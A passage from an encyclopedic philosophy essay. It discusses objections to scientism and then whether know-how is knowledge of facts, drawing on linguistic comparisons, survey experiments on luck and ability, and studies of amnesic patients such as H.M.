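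The crossword comparison shows how scientists can rely on their senses without treating them as infallible. Logic is harder to fit in, because we need it to tell whether two answers conflict. The comparison also doesn't remove the dilemma. Hietanen and colleagues agree with de Ridder that nobody can make something valuable from material with no value at all, and they accept that common sense must have some worth if science is to build on it. But if some common sense is good enough to be knowledge, people had knowledge before there was any science. A defender of strong scientism must either deny that any common sense is knowledge or count ordinary looking and remembering as science, which is how Coyne and Boudry would treat the plumber.

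### Everyday facts, history, mathematics and one's own mind

Critics also give examples of things people know without science. One in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a parent who knows that a toddler likes being tickled. Hietanen and colleagues would say that good everyday reasoning can always become science if it is scrutinized scientifically. Perhaps a psychologist could show that toddlers laugh when tickled whether or not they enjoy it, and the parent would have to reconsider. But the fact that scientists could correct the parent doesn't show that the parent has no knowledge without them.

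The example also counts against weak scientism, if that is the view that science is the best source for every fact. The best way to find out whether there is beer in the fridge is to open the door.

History refutes Rosenberg's version if historians know anything about the past, as they surely do. Whether it refutes the broad versions is less clear. Wilhelm Dilthey, R. G. Collingwood and Oakeshott all thought that historical understanding was systematic but separate from science, because historians interpret what people did freely and for reasons, and rocks don't need this kind of interpretation. Hietanen and colleagues stress what the disciplines share. Historians and biologists both try to rule out rival explanations, and both trust a result more when independent sources support it. A historian may work out why a general retreated by imagining herself in his position, but she will check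 her idea against his letters and orders, and drop it if they show that he never knew the enemy was near. Imagination gives her a hypothesis in a way that has no parallel in geology, but the evidence for it is fairly ordinary.

Mathematics raises the opposite problem, since mathematicians seem to need no observations at all. An ancient proof shows that there are infinitely many prime numbers. If there were only finitely many, you could list them all, multiply them together and add 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list would leave a remainder of 1, so no prime on the list divides it. But every whole number above 1 has at least one prime factor, so the list must have left a prime out. For example, the list 2, 3 and 5 gives 31, which is a prime not on the list. You can follow this proof without observing anything, and no experiment would make its conclusion more certain.

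Rosenberg called mathematics one of the two great challenges for scientism. He found it hard to see how we ever learned anything about numbers if they are abstract objects that can't affect us. Gurpreet Rattan, in *Scientism and the Limits of Objective Thinking* (2025), thinks this starts in the wrong place, because scientists use mathematics constantly and a defender of science should start from what they do. In Rattan's view, science is distinguished by shared methods whose authority all its practitioners accept. Proof is such a method, so mathematics belongs with physics. This is a sensible way to include mathematics, but it gives up the idea that science is *empirical* inquiry, which is what "science" meant even in the broad sense.

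People also know things about their own minds. If you have a headache, you know it without testing any hypotheses. Introspection isn't always so dependable, and Peels himself allows that our beliefs about why we did something in the past might turn out too unreliable to count as knowledge. So psychologists can check some of our introspective beliefs, but they don't seem able to correct you about whether your head hurts now. If they found a pattern of brain activity that always accompanied headaches, they could have found it only by asking people whether their heads hurt. Similarly, people first checked thermometers against their sense of touch, but later used them to correct it. But touch can be wrong about water because water has a temperature whether or not anyone feels it, whereas a headache you don't feel hardly seems to be a headache. If this is right, introspection is a better source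 than science for at least one kind of truth.

### Right and wrong

Everybody agrees that the claim that you have a headache is either true or false, but philosophers disagree on whether moral judgements can be true or false at all. If it is true that the bombing of Dresden was wrong, and we know it, we did not learn this from chemistry or economics, so strong scientism seems to be false. If the judgement is neither true nor false, it is not a counterexample to the claim that all true factual claims come from science.

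The logical positivists, a group of philosophers that formed in Vienna in the 1920s, gave a reason for the second view. They held that a statement about the world is meaningful only if observation or experiment could in principle confirm it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of them concluded that "It is wrong to steal" just expresses a feeling, like saying "Boo, stealing". The principle is hard to defend because it is difficult to say which observation would confirm the principle itself. Rattan describes a less demanding version, on which moral sentences can't express knowledge because no method for settling moral questions is accepted by everyone. But there can be a truth to find even when people disagree about how to find it.

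Coyne discussed the bombing of Dresden with the philosopher Philip Kitcher in *Philip Kitcher and I discuss "scientism"* (2012), on Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True. Coyne said that the bombing was immoral if you accept, as nearly everyone does, that it is usually wrong to inflict unnecessary death on civilians. He regarded that premise as a subjective value, not knowledge. He may be right, but he needs an argument that doesn't depend on scientism. It would be circular to say that moral judgements can't be knowledge because scientists can't establish them, and then conclude that scientism has no moral counterexamples.

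Value judgements also play a part in science. To call a result statistically significant, researchers have to choose how much confidence they need, and the right level depends on what is at stake. They would reasonably want more evidence that a drug is safe than that a new paint dries quickly. A defender of scientism can answer that this choice affects when researchers *accept* a claim, not whether it is true. But accepting a claim on enough evidence is a large part of knowing it, so anyone who denies that we can know anything about values has to explain how we know what evidence is enough.

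Judgements of beauty raise the same question about truth, but Kitcher's claim for the arts is that knowledge sometimes advances because people acquire new concepts, even if they learn no new true statement. He says that great artists and some historians and anthropologists teach us to divide up the world differently. Coyne replied that a new concept only suggests hypotheses. According to a well-known story, the chemist August Kekulé discovered the ring structure of benzene after a dream. Coyne's point is that if Kekulé had instead got the idea from a painting of monkeys holding each other's tails, chemists would still have had to test it.

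Coyne is right about benzene, because the structure of a molecule is a fact. But he assumes that only facts count as knowledge, which Kitcher denies. If Kitcher is right, concepts, like know-how, may be an exception to the claim that all knowledge comes from science, though not to the claim about facts.

### Kitcher's dilemma

Most of the replies so far broaden the usual meaning of "science", so that the plumber, the historian and the mathematician are all doing science or something very like it. In the same exchange, Kitcher asked Coyne what he meant by the scientific method. If it is just the use of perception, memory and inference, then all human knowledge comes from science, but only because people have no other capacities to use. The thesis is then trivial. If science is something more specific, the thesis is false, because it excludes things that people do know.

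Coyne might say that the scientific method is to frame hypotheses and test them against evidence. Kitcher answers that this depends on what counts as a hypothesis and as evidence. If the terms are understood loosely enough, even painters and composers test hypotheses, and the thesis is trivial again. He adds that particle physicists, geneticists and psychologists work in such different ways that they can have very little method in common.

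Coyne offered to call what plumbers, archaeologists and physicists all do "secular reason", and to keep "science" for what scientists do. He cared about the difference between secular reason and ways of forming beliefs that rest only on revelation, dogma and authority. This distinction is not trivial, since millions of people believe they have learned truths from revelation. But with the terms used this way, Coyne is claiming that secular reason, rather than science, is the only source of knowledge. Kitcher, who thinks that no existing religion gives us knowledge of the supernatural, had little reason to object.

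### One connected web

Boudry thinks the essential part of scientism is that all our knowledge belongs to one connected web, an idea he takes from Quine. A plumber's knowledge connects with physics, for example, because fluid dynamics explains why pipes leak. He thinks we can be confident that a method is rubbish if it has no connection with the sciences or with anything else we know. His examples include revelation, personal intuition and reading tea leaves.

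Boudry worried that Hietanen and colleagues had made scientism trivial by saying that science adopts any method that works. If tea leaves turned out to predict the future, scientists would eventually have to start reading them. Scientism would still be true on the opportunist definition, because reading tea leaves would then be part of science. Boudry called this "lame". Such a discovery would overturn the scientific picture of the world, so a thesis that would remain true anyway isn't very informative.

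Boudry's own version does better on this test. If people could read the future in tea leaves, and nobody could connect this with anything else we know, his thesis would be false. So it is a real claim about the world, and a plausible one. Its weak point is the word "connected". Boudry thinks that theology and much of metaphysics are too detached from science to be trustworthy. But some pure mathematics has no known connection with anything observed, and we trust it more than most of physics. He could reply that mathematicians reason in the same way whether or not physicists use their results. But then the way of reasoning is what matters, and theologians and metaphysicians claim to reason logically too, so Boudry would have to examine their premises and arguments one at a time.

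Boudry also says that plumbing is not a science but is continuous with science. If so, the plumber's knowledge of where the leak is didn't come from science. Boudry has defended the claim that plumbers and scientists find things out in basically the same way. That is a reason to distrust people who claim a completely different way of knowing, but not to say that our knowledge comes from science rather than from plumbing, since the continuity is mutual.

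### Science in a crisis

Rattan presents another dilemma about what "science" means, based on Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. In what Kuhn called normal science, researchers agree on which past achievements to imitate and which methods to use, and they make steady progress on problems they expect to solve. Extraordinary science begins when too many results do not fit. Researchers then argue about first principles, often philosophically, and have trouble understanding one another. During the crisis that led to quantum mechanics, Wolfgang Pauli wrote that physics was too difficult for him and that he wished he had been a film comedian.

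Rattan takes scientism to be the view that science sets the limits of objective thinking, and argues against it as follows:

1. "Science" means either normal science alone or normal and extraordinary science together.
2. If it means normal science alone, we can see why people give it such authority, but then extraordinary science is not objective thinking.
3. If it includes extraordinary science, it no longer has the shared methods and steady progress that earned it this authority.
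4. Extraordinary science *is* objective thinking, since it gave us the theories that scientists now accept.
5. So science does not set the limits of objective thinking.

The argument works against anyone who trusts science because scientists agree on their methods. Hietanen and colleagues could reject premise 3, because they trust science on the grounds that its claims can be checked. Physicists in Pauli's day disagreed about the foundations of their subject, but they could still check each other's claims. Any new theory had to predict the colours of light that atoms give off, and other physicists could measure those. This is a good answer as far as the measurements go. But Rattan argues that physicists in a crisis also reason as philosophers do, about which assumptions to give up and what a good theory should explain. Defenders of scientism can count this reasoning as science, as Quine would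 have, but then it is hard to see why the same kind of reasoning wouldn't also be science when philosophers use it to discuss ethics.

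## What language and ordinary judgments show

Whether Anna's skill on a bicycle counts against the claim about science depends partly on whether it is knowledge of a fact. Intellectualists say it is, because "knows how" seems to work in English like "knows where" and "knows when". The argument would be weak if the pattern held only in English, or if ordinary speakers judged particular cases of know-how quite differently from cases of factual knowledge.

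### Languages with another verb

The French for "Marie knows how to swim" is "Marie sait nager", literally "Marie knows to swim". The Italian "Maria sa nuotare" has the same form. Neither sentence contains a word for "how", so neither seems to mention a question that the swimmer can answer. In 2003, Ian Rumfitt used sentences like these to argue that intellectualists had overstated the evidence from language.

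Stanley replied that the French sentence contains a "how" that nobody pronounces. This is more plausible because French speakers can also put a question after the same verb. But Russian has a separate verb for skills, "umet", which never takes a question or a "that" clause, so it is hard to see where a silent "how" could go.

Russian speakers can report know-how either with the verb *umet* or with their ordinary verb for "know" and a question word, and Ditter (2016) noticed that one report can be true when the other is false. A Russian can say without contradiction that John *knows how* to play the piano, using the ordinary verb, but deny it using *umet*. In Italian, "Mario sa come nuotare" (with the word for "how") may be true of a man who can't swim, while "Mario sa nuotare" is false of him. Ditter concluded that the two Russian constructions describe different states. If he is right, English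 "knows how" is ambiguous, because English speakers use it for both. Rumfitt found a trace of the same distinction in the English verb "learn". Someone who has learned to swim can swim, but someone who has learned *how* to swim may only have picked up information.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an intellectualist reply that distinguishes how one plays the piano from how I could play it myself. Suppose that John has sat through his daughter's piano lessons for years. He knows how one plays, but he doesn't know how to play himself. This is the natural reading of the Russian sentence, and it isn't contradictory. But according to this reply, it would be contradictory to say that John knows how he himself could play the piano but doesn't know how to play it. So the Russian question form may also describe a skill when it is about John himself, and the contrast may be between how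 one does it and how I do it.

This explains Ditter's sentence, but opponents needn't agree that the last combination is contradictory. The learner at the pool knows of a certain way of swimming that it is a way *she* could swim. An anti-intellectualist will say that she knows how she could swim but still doesn't know how to swim.

Intellectualists can also argue from translation. If "John knows how to play the piano" correctly translates the Russian sentence with "umet", then the two sentences are true in the same circumstances. So if the English sentence is true only when John knows a fact, the Russian one is too, whatever its grammar. But a Russian philosopher could argue in the opposite direction. "Umet" seems to relate John to an activity, and if the English sentence means the same, then it relates him to an activity too. Even if the translation is correct, it doesn't show which sentence's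 grammar is the better guide to what both are about.

### Know-how without ability

Whatever the grammar, most people feel that knowing how to swim is connected to being able to swim. Early intellectualists denied that know-how *requires* ability, citing a pianist who lost her arms and a ski instructor who can't perform the stunts she teaches.

John Bengson and Marc Moffett added detail to the second example. Pat has taught complex ski stunts for twenty years, and some of his students have competed in the Olympics, but he has never been able to do the stunts himself. In 2009 Bengson, Moffett and Jennifer Wright described Pat to 190 people. Of these, 81 per cent said both that he knows how to perform the stunts and that he is unable to do them.

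In *Knowing How and Being Able*, Beth Barker (2024) argues that everyone in the debate should nevertheless accept that know-how requires ability. Pat knows how his students could do the stunts, and so knows how one does them. But Stanley and Williamson say that the relevant know-how is knowledge of a way to do something *oneself*. Nothing in the story suggests that Pat knows a way for himself to do the stunts, so by their own account he isn't an example of know-how without ability.

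Bengson and Moffett anticipated this objection. They compared Pat with Albert, an unathletic scientist who has never skied but has studied the mechanics of the stunts. Albert knows how one does the stunts, but they say only Pat knows how *to* do them, because Pat is in a state that could guide somebody in performing them successfully. Barker replies that Albert's knowledge could guide a skier too, since we can imagine someone on the slope thinking about which muscle to contract next. So on Bengson and Moffett's own definition, Albert also knows how to do the stunts, which they wanted to deny. Barker suspects that we are more willing to say Pat knows how to do the stunts because he knows how to *teach* them, which is a different skill.

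In the pianist's case, Barker distinguishes a general ability from the opportunity to use it. A pastry chef who has run out of butter can't make laminated dough this morning, but she still has the ability to. Similarly, the pianist lost her hands but kept her ability. If she still knows a way she could play if she had hands, she has the general ability to play in that way. If she knows no such way, she no longer knows how to play.

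Barker's treatment of Pat's two kinds of knowledge is convincing, but the comparison with the chef is less so, because the chef uses butter, whereas hands are part of the pianist. Barker also accepts that if arthritis keeps Pat from doing the stunts, and Pat knows a way he could do them without it, then he has the ability and merely can't exercise it. It is odd to say that a man is able to do something he has never done and physically cannot do. If "ability" means what a person could do now by trying, the pianist shows that know-how doesn't require it. If the word also covers what she could do with a different body, know-how may well require ability, but then the requirement is much easier to meet.

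Barker thinks intellectualist accounts are compatible with the claim that know-how requires ability, and that the real disagreement is about whether ability is *enough* for know-how.

### Ability without know-how

In *Abilities and Know-How Attributions* (2012), Glick argues, with qualifications, that knowing how to do something is simply having the ability to do it. His main reason comes from what learning to do things involves. He also distinguishes two sorts of ability. Any view on which ability is enough for know-how needs a distinction of this kind because of cases like Hawley's smoker, Susie, who annoys Joe by tapping on her cigarette pack without noticing. Almost nobody on either side of the debate thinks that she knows how to annoy him, and the usual explanation is that she can't do it intentionally.

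Bengson and Moffett imagined Irina, a novice figure skater who wants to perform a jump called the salchow. She is wrong about which edges of her skates to take off from and land on. But a neurological abnormality makes her move differently from how she thinks she is moving, and by coincidence it turns every attempt into a perfect salchow. As *One More Twist ~ Knowledge How and Ability* (2019) reports, the vast majority of the people they surveyed judged that Irina is able to do a salchow but doesn't know how.

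Carter and Czarnecki, in *(Anti)-Anti-Intellectualism and the Sufficiency Thesis*, accept that Irina lacks know-how but deny that she has the ability. They compare her with a man imagined by the philosopher Keith Lehrer, who has a device secretly implanted in his head that makes him form correct beliefs about the temperature. He is always right, but it would be strange to give him credit for it. In the same way, Irina's jumps come from a disorder cut off from the rest of her mind, so they don't show an ability of *hers*.

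Anti-intellectualists need a distinction like this anyway, or they would have to say that anyone who reliably sneezes in bright light knows how to sneeze. But the distinction brings them closer to intellectualists. Irina's success would presumably be her own if what she did matched what she took herself to be doing. An intellectualist will say that having this match is knowing a fact about how to do a salchow. Carter and Czarnecki could answer that the match is coordination between her intentions and her movements, and need not involve knowing any fact.

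People who answer questions about Pat and Irina may be influenced by the wording, or by what they think the questioner wants. Harmon and Horne (2016), in *Evidence for anti-intellectualism about know-how from a sentence recognition task*, therefore ran two experiments that tested people's memory for sentences, to find out which concepts had come to mind, instead of asking for verdicts. The results suggested that people think of know-how as having the right skills or abilities, rather than as knowledge of facts. This is some evidence about how people think, but concepts can come to mind together without being the same, as "doctor" and "hospital" do.

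### The lucky light bulb

A belief that is true only by luck isn't knowledge. So if know-how is knowledge of a fact, a person whose belief about how to do something is true only by luck shouldn't know how to do it. Cath's *Knowing How Without Knowing That* presents a case in which such a person does seem to know how.

Charlie wants to change a light bulb but knows almost nothing about bulbs. He consults *The Idiot's Guide to Everyday Jobs*, finds clear and accurate instructions, and understands them perfectly. But the book's disgruntled author had written false instructions for every job. At the printer's, a computer error replaced the light bulb entry in a single copy with random text, which by an incredible coincidence gave the right method. Charlie happened to read that copy.

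Cath argues as follows:

1. Charlie knows how to change a light bulb.
2. Charlie doesn't know that the method in the book is a way for him to change a light bulb, because his belief is true only by luck.
3. So knowing how to change a light bulb is not knowing that some method is a way to change one.

One case in which luck destroys knowing that but not knowing how is enough to refute intellectualism, even if luck destroys both in other cases.

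An intellectualist who rejects premise 2 must say that Charlie's lucky belief is knowledge, contrary to what nearly everybody has concluded from Gettier cases. Stanley pointed out that we are more tolerant of luck when we talk about knowing the answer to a question. In an example of John Hawthorne's, a teacher hands each child a note with the name of a city on it, and only one note has "Vienna" on it. The child who gets that note seems to know the answer to "What is the capital of Austria?", although the child is right by luck. So tolerance of luck may not be peculiar to know-how.

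This groups "knows how" with "knows what" again, as intellectualists want. But the child doesn't know *that* Vienna is the capital of Austria. If the example is good, it suggests that "knows what" and similar phrases don't always describe knowledge of facts either. If it is a loose way of talking, then perhaps we are also talking loosely about Charlie, and that would be a reason to reject premise 1.

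Hawley gives another reason to doubt premise 1. Someone who succeeds by a lucky guess doesn't seem to show know-how, so know-how must require some sort of justification. But Charlie followed a book he had no reason to distrust rather than guessing, and you could safely ask him to change a bulb.

Cath later suggested as a compromise that know-how is a special, practical kind of factual knowledge that luck does not destroy. Stanley and Williamson had already warned that if know-how differs too much from other factual knowledge, we may only have recreated the old distinction "in other terms".

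Carter and Pritchard argue in *Knowledge-How and Epistemic Luck* that only some kinds of luck destroy know-how. They think that people can have know-how when nothing goes wrong but something easily could have, but that this kind of luck rules out knowledge of facts. For example, a driver looks at the one real barn in a district full of fake barn fronts and believes that it is a barn. Many philosophers deny that he knows this, since any of the others would have fooled him. If luck actually comes between a person's method and their success, as when two mistakes cancel out, Carter and Pritchard think it destroys know-how as well as knowledge of facts.

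Changing a light bulb is also rather unlike swimming, because a beginner can learn it from a page. Cath's two other examples are about juggling. In the first, a clown teaches Jodie to juggle, and she becomes good at it. Jodie has false memories of learning things and owns a very reliable detector that warns her about them. The next day it goes off by mistake. She sensibly concludes that her memory is false and stops believing that the way she learned is a way to juggle. Yet she still seems to know how to juggle. In the second, Lucy gets the same warning but can't give up her belief. It is true, but she has excellent reason to distrust it, so it doesn't seem to be knowledge.

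Intellectualists could reply that Jodie still believes it in a less demanding sense. Robert Stalnaker thinks that believing something is roughly being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it were true. If somebody threw Jodie three balls, she might well juggle them in the clown's way, whatever she said about it. So she may believe it after all, but the alarm is still evidence against it, which puts her in Lucy's position. The juggling cases therefore seem harder for intellectualists than the light bulb, although they depend on our feeling sure about people with very unusual memories.

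### Asking people about luck

Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd (2019), in *Knowledge-how, Understanding-why and Epistemic Luck*, recruited 582 people, partly from an online marketplace and partly through philosophy blogs, to test a version of the light bulb story. They analysed 448 people's answers after excluding those who misunderstood the story or didn't finish. Each person read one of eight stories, half of which were about understanding why something happened. In the lucky version of the light bulb story, Charlie goes to a library where pranksters have replaced every copy of a manual except one with a fake, and he picks up the genuine copy. In the other version, all the copies are genuine. Readers rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Charlie knows how to change a light bulb, and that he knows that the method in the book is a way to do it.

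The average rating for know-how was 5.80 when Charlie was lucky and 4.93 when he wasn't. In a second story with different characters, the average was again higher with luck (5.16) than without it (4.41). Ratings for knowledge of the fact were slightly lower with luck in both stories.

Luck seems unlikely to improve anyone's know-how, and Carter and colleagues found the result almost inexplicable. Perhaps all the fake manuals made Charlie look well informed by comparison. If so, the figures are better evidence about the stories than about know-how.

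Luck lowered ratings of factual knowledge mainly among people trained in philosophy. Among those with a master's degree or a doctorate in the subject, agreement that the character knows the fact was 4.40 with luck and 5.85 without it. Everyone else gave almost the same rating in both cases, 5.78 and 5.87. For know-how, both groups gave higher ratings with luck, though the philosophers' ratings were somewhat lower overall. So only the philosophers clearly treated the two kinds of knowledge differently, as anti-intellectualists would predict. They may have seen something that others missed, or they may have remembered from their courses that luck destroys knowledge "that" and applied the lesson wherever they saw the word.

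Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023), in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, got very different results. In one of their stories, Alvin wants to congratulate whoever has won a promotion. He wrongly believes that Ed got it, and he also wrongly believes that a certain email address is Ed's. In fact Susan got the promotion and the address is hers, so his message reaches the right person. In another, Alvin wants to lose a lottery whose prize is a cruise, and he does, either by sheer odds or because he has found out which number will win. In a third, Mary leads thirsty travellers towards a mirage, and there happens to be a hidden pool at the same spot. People rated from −50 to 50 how far they agreed that the character knew how to do what he or she did:

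| Story | People | Average without luck | Average with luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and two similar stories | 478 | 40 | 4 |
| Lottery | 157 | 39 | −7 |
| Desert | 159 | 18 | −19 |

Judgments about whether the characters knew the relevant fact and whether they acted intentionally fell in the same way. Pavese and colleagues take this to support the view that doing something on purpose requires knowing facts about how to do it.

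The two sets of results may not conflict. Alvin's message arrives because two false beliefs cancel out, and Mary is wrong about what she saw. Charlie in the library has no false beliefs about light bulbs, and he got his true ones from an accurate book. Carter and Pritchard draw roughly this distinction between kinds of luck. Cath's original story falls in between, because the instructions are accurate only by a fluke.

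The stories are also about things like emailing a new supervisor or finding water, where knowing how looks like having a piece of information. Cases of luck are harder to construct for a real skill. Suppose a woman learned the breaststroke from the only accurate page in a bad book. After a month in the pool, she has much better evidence than the book gave her that her way of swimming works, so her belief is no longer true by luck. Surveys about luck may therefore provide very little evidence about the skills that interested Ryle.

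### English and Japanese speakers

Most of the people in these surveys answered in English. *Knowledge-how, ability, and linguistic variance* compares English and Japanese speakers and finds enormous differences.

In one story, a student called Tom has never skied. Before a skiing holiday, he studies a beginners' book from cover to cover and repeatedly watches skiing videos. When asked whether Tom knows how to ski, 19 per cent of 99 English speakers said yes, compared with 68 per cent of 108 Japanese speakers.

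Another story is about Ken, a schoolboy who sings out of tune. While he is asleep, a surgeon hired by his father operates on him to make him a good singer. Ken knows nothing about the operation, but the next time he goes to karaoke he sings perfectly. In this case, 79 per cent of 98 English speakers said that Ken knows how to sing well, compared with 17 per cent of 103 Japanese speakers.

Most of the English speakers judged that reading about skiing wasn't enough for know-how, but that a newly acquired ability to sing was. Most of the Japanese speakers had the opposite opinion in both cases. An earlier survey asked people to pick out unnatural sentences. In one sentence, a speaker who can't swim claims to know how to, having read a book about it. About 63 per cent of English speakers objected to it, compared with 16 per cent of Japanese speakers for one Japanese version and 3 per cent for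 another. But around 80 per cent of each group found it unnatural to claim to know how to spell "silhouette" without being able to spell it.

One explanation is that the Japanese phrase means something like "knows how one ought to do it". Tom has learned how one ought to ski, but Ken has never learned how one ought to sing. Anyone who knows how one ought to spell a word can normally spell it, which would explain the agreement about "silhouette". The earlier survey's researchers also found hardly any examples online of Japanese speakers using such phrases for physical abilities like swimming, for which they use their word for "can".

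If this is right, the Japanese speakers needn't disagree with the English speakers about Tom. They may be answering whether Tom knows how one skis, while the English speakers answer whether he could do it himself. Intellectualists explained Ditter's Russian sentence with the same two readings. English speakers aren't entirely consistent, though. Because Tom has only read about skiing, most denied that he knows how to ski, but 81 per cent of Bengson and colleagues' participants thought that Pat knows how to do stunts he has never been able to do.

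An intellectualist could welcome the Japanese results, because what Tom has learned is clearly a set of facts, and Japanese speakers call this knowing how. But this isn't the kind of know-how in dispute, since nobody denies that a person can know facts about skiing. An anti-intellectualist can point out that Japanese speakers seem not to use the word "know" for a swimmer's skill at all. This suggests that English speakers may call the skill knowledge only out of linguistic habit, though Japanese speakers could be the ones missing something.

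### From words to states of mind

Stanley once wrote that scientists could hardly discover that knowing how to swim is something other than what "knowing how to swim" expresses. In a sense this is obviously true, but a Japanese philosopher could say the same about the Japanese phrase, which seems to express something different. Both philosophers would be right about their own words without having found out what goes on in a swimmer.

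Usage is still some evidence about know-how. Pavese and colleagues point out that philosophers have always tested their theories against judgments about cases, and that a survey can at least show whether other people share those judgments. If a theory implied that Susie knows how to annoy Joe, we would suspect that it was about something other than know-how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares know-how with belief. We say that people believe *that* something is so, and treating beliefs as attitudes to propositions also helps us explain what people do, so the grammatical and psychological evidence support each other. Ideally, a theory of know-how would have both kinds of support too.

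The grammar of know-how, however, differs between languages, and people's judgments about who knows how to do something vary with the story they are given and sometimes with their education. A swimmer from Osaka and a swimmer from Liverpool may have learned by the same sort of practice and move through the water in the same way. The English swimmer's friends say that she knows how to swim, and the Japanese swimmer's friends say that she can. It would be surprising if their minds differed because of this. To find out whether a swimmer's skill resembles her knowledge that Turin is in Italy, we would have to look at how she acquires, stores and loses the skill.

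## What amnesia, motor learning and animal skill show

Some people with brain damage can't remember new facts but can still learn new skills, and several philosophers think that these people refute intellectualism. The argument relies on psychologists' distinction between declarative memory, which is memory for facts and events, and procedural memory, which shows itself in improved performance. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pavese sets it out roughly like this:

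1. Procedural memory and declarative memory are separate systems.
2. Motor skill lies wholly in procedural memory.
3. Knowledge of facts lies wholly in declarative memory.
4. So motor skill is not knowledge of facts.

The argument doesn't depend on how people report know-how in any language. If the premises are true, a Japanese-speaking swimmer and an English-speaking swimmer both store their stroke in one memory system and the fact that Paris is the capital of France in another.

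### H.M. and the star

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes from a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy, whom researchers called H.M. The seizures became much rarer, but H.M. forgot daily events almost as fast as they happened. Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968), in *Further analysis of the hippocampal amnesic syndrome*, quoted his remark that "Every day is alone in itself". His intelligence was not impaired, and they put his IQ in 1962 at 118.

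Brenda Milner tested whether H.M., a patient with amnesia, could learn a skill. She had him trace a double-outlined star in pencil while he could see the star and his hand only in a mirror, so his hand seemed to go the wrong way. Squire (2009), in *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience*, reports that H.M. learned to do this in ten trials and kept the skill across three days. He did 30 trials in all, according to AtlanticOER's *Introduction to Memory*. At the end he had no memory of ever having done the task.

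He kept the skill for much longer than that. In a later series of tests, he did seven trials per session on three successive days, then again after a week, 15 days and nearly a year (graph in Macmillan's *Implicit memory without explicit memory*). Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993), in *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease*, found that he still had the skill at the last of these sessions. They also found that patients with amnesia or Alzheimer's disease learned mirror tracing as well as healthy people did, and could apply it to a new pattern.

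In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire showed that amnesic patients can learn skills other than hand movements. Their patients learned to read mirror-reversed words at the normal rate, although they remembered little about the task or the words. Squire (2020) recalls that the result reminded him and Cohen of Ryle, and they subtitled their paper "dissociation of knowing how and knowing that".

Evidence for two memory systems is stronger when one group of patients can do only the first of two tasks and another group can do only the second. With one group alone, the task they fail may simply be harder. In a 1996 experiment by Barbara Knowlton, Squire and others, people used four cues to predict rain or sunshine. The cues made an outcome more or less likely but didn't guarantee it, so it was hard to succeed by memorising answers. Amnesic patients learned to make the predictions but couldn't answer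 questions about the training. Patients with Parkinson's disease remembered the training but didn't learn to make the predictions.

This is strong evidence for premise 1, with one correction. In 1988 Squire and a colleague replaced "procedural" with "nondeclarative", because amnesic patients had kept many different abilities, which depend on different parts of the brain. The argument only requires that motor skill lie outside the declarative system, so it doesn't depend on there being a single procedural system.

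Premise 3 is harder to assess. H.M. learned a few facts after his operation. Milner and colleagues report that he recognised President Kennedy on a coin, said that Kennedy had been assassinated, and drew an accurate floor plan of a house he had moved into after becoming amnesic. Another patient, E.P., had an even worse memory. Squire's group spent 24 sessions over 12 weeks trying to teach him 48 three-word sentences such as "Medicine cured hiccups". He could then supply the missing last word in 18.8 per cent of them, whereas healthy people managed 49.5 per cent after two sessions. When the researchers replaced the middle word with a synonym, such as "relieved" for "cured", E.P. got only one answer right, while the healthy people did almost as well as before.

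E.P. resembles Ryle's man who could recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but couldn't use it to work out another distance. E.P. seems to have learned a response to certain words, not that medicine cured hiccups. So even when amnesic patients learn sentences, they may not be learning facts, which supports premise 3. But Ryle also thought that people can adapt a skill to new circumstances. By that standard, E.P. had no skill with the sentences either, while the patients who transferred their mirror tracing to a new pattern had something like a skill.

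### What H.M. had to be told

Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, reject premise 2. They point out that somebody explained the task to H.M. every time he did it. He used what he had just heard, and forgetting it later doesn't show that he didn't need it. In a 2010 experiment by Shumita Roy and Norman Park, amnesic patients got better from day to day at using unfamiliar tools, but only if the researchers told them again each day what the tool was for and how to use it. Stanley and Krakauer add that a tennis match wouldn't go well if a player needed constant reminders of what a racket is.

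They accept that something improved without any memory of facts. They call it motor acuity. As it improves, movements become smoother and vary less from one attempt to the next, which they compare to getting better at seeing which way a line slants. They think this is not knowledge. On their view, a skill combines acuity with growing knowledge of what to do. The high jumpers who adopted the Fosbury flop, for example, first had to learn of a new way to jump and then practise it.

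This is a good objection to premise 2 as it stands. H.M. could not have traced the star on purpose without knowing that he was supposed to trace it. But intellectualists need more than this. Suppose that on the third day Milner had given the same explanation to H.M. and to a newcomer. H.M. would presumably have traced the star better, and the explanation can't account for the difference, because they both heard it.

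Critics have therefore replaced premise 2 with the claim that know-how does not consist *entirely* of declarative knowledge. Stanley and Krakauer seem to accept at least this much about skill. In the commentary *Knowledge and skill*, researchers from Groningen also object that the argument that skill depends on knowledge assumes the two are separate. Stanley and Krakauer themselves say that people need perceptual acuity even to tell you the colour of a desk. If so, knowledge also depends on skill.

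Other intellectualists have tried to accept the procedural part without giving up their view. Cath suggests that know-how may require the procedural part without including it. You need working eyes to know from a newspaper who won the election, but your eyesight is not part of what you know. The comparison is less convincing for mirror tracing, since H.M.'s improvement looks like what we would call learning how to do it. Pavese instead treats the motor system's representations as practical representations that belong to the swimmer's special way of grasping a fact. Premise 3 would then be false, because knowing this kind of fact would partly depend on something outside declarative memory.

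Felix and Stephens (2020), in *A Naturalistic Perspective on Knowledge How*, answer that a person who grasps a truth practically must know how to act correctly on it, and that this further knowledge can't be knowledge of a truth. H.M. illustrates their point, since he learned the same truth about what to do with the star each day but kept getting better at doing it.

A musician's case makes it harder to treat everything the patients gained as acuity. *New Learning of Music after Bilateral Medial Temporal Lobe Damage* describes LSJ, an illustrator and skilled amateur violist who lost most of her memory after a brain infection. She practised new viola pieces from the score and played them better than a piece she hadn't practised, both on the same day and 14 days later, although she didn't realise she had seen them before. Stanley and Krakauer can fairly say that she had known for decades how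 to read music and could see from the score what to play. But nobody had to teach her again how to hold the bow. Her improvement on a particular piece also seems closer to what musicians ordinarily call learning it than to an improvement in eyesight.

### A cursor that goes the wrong way

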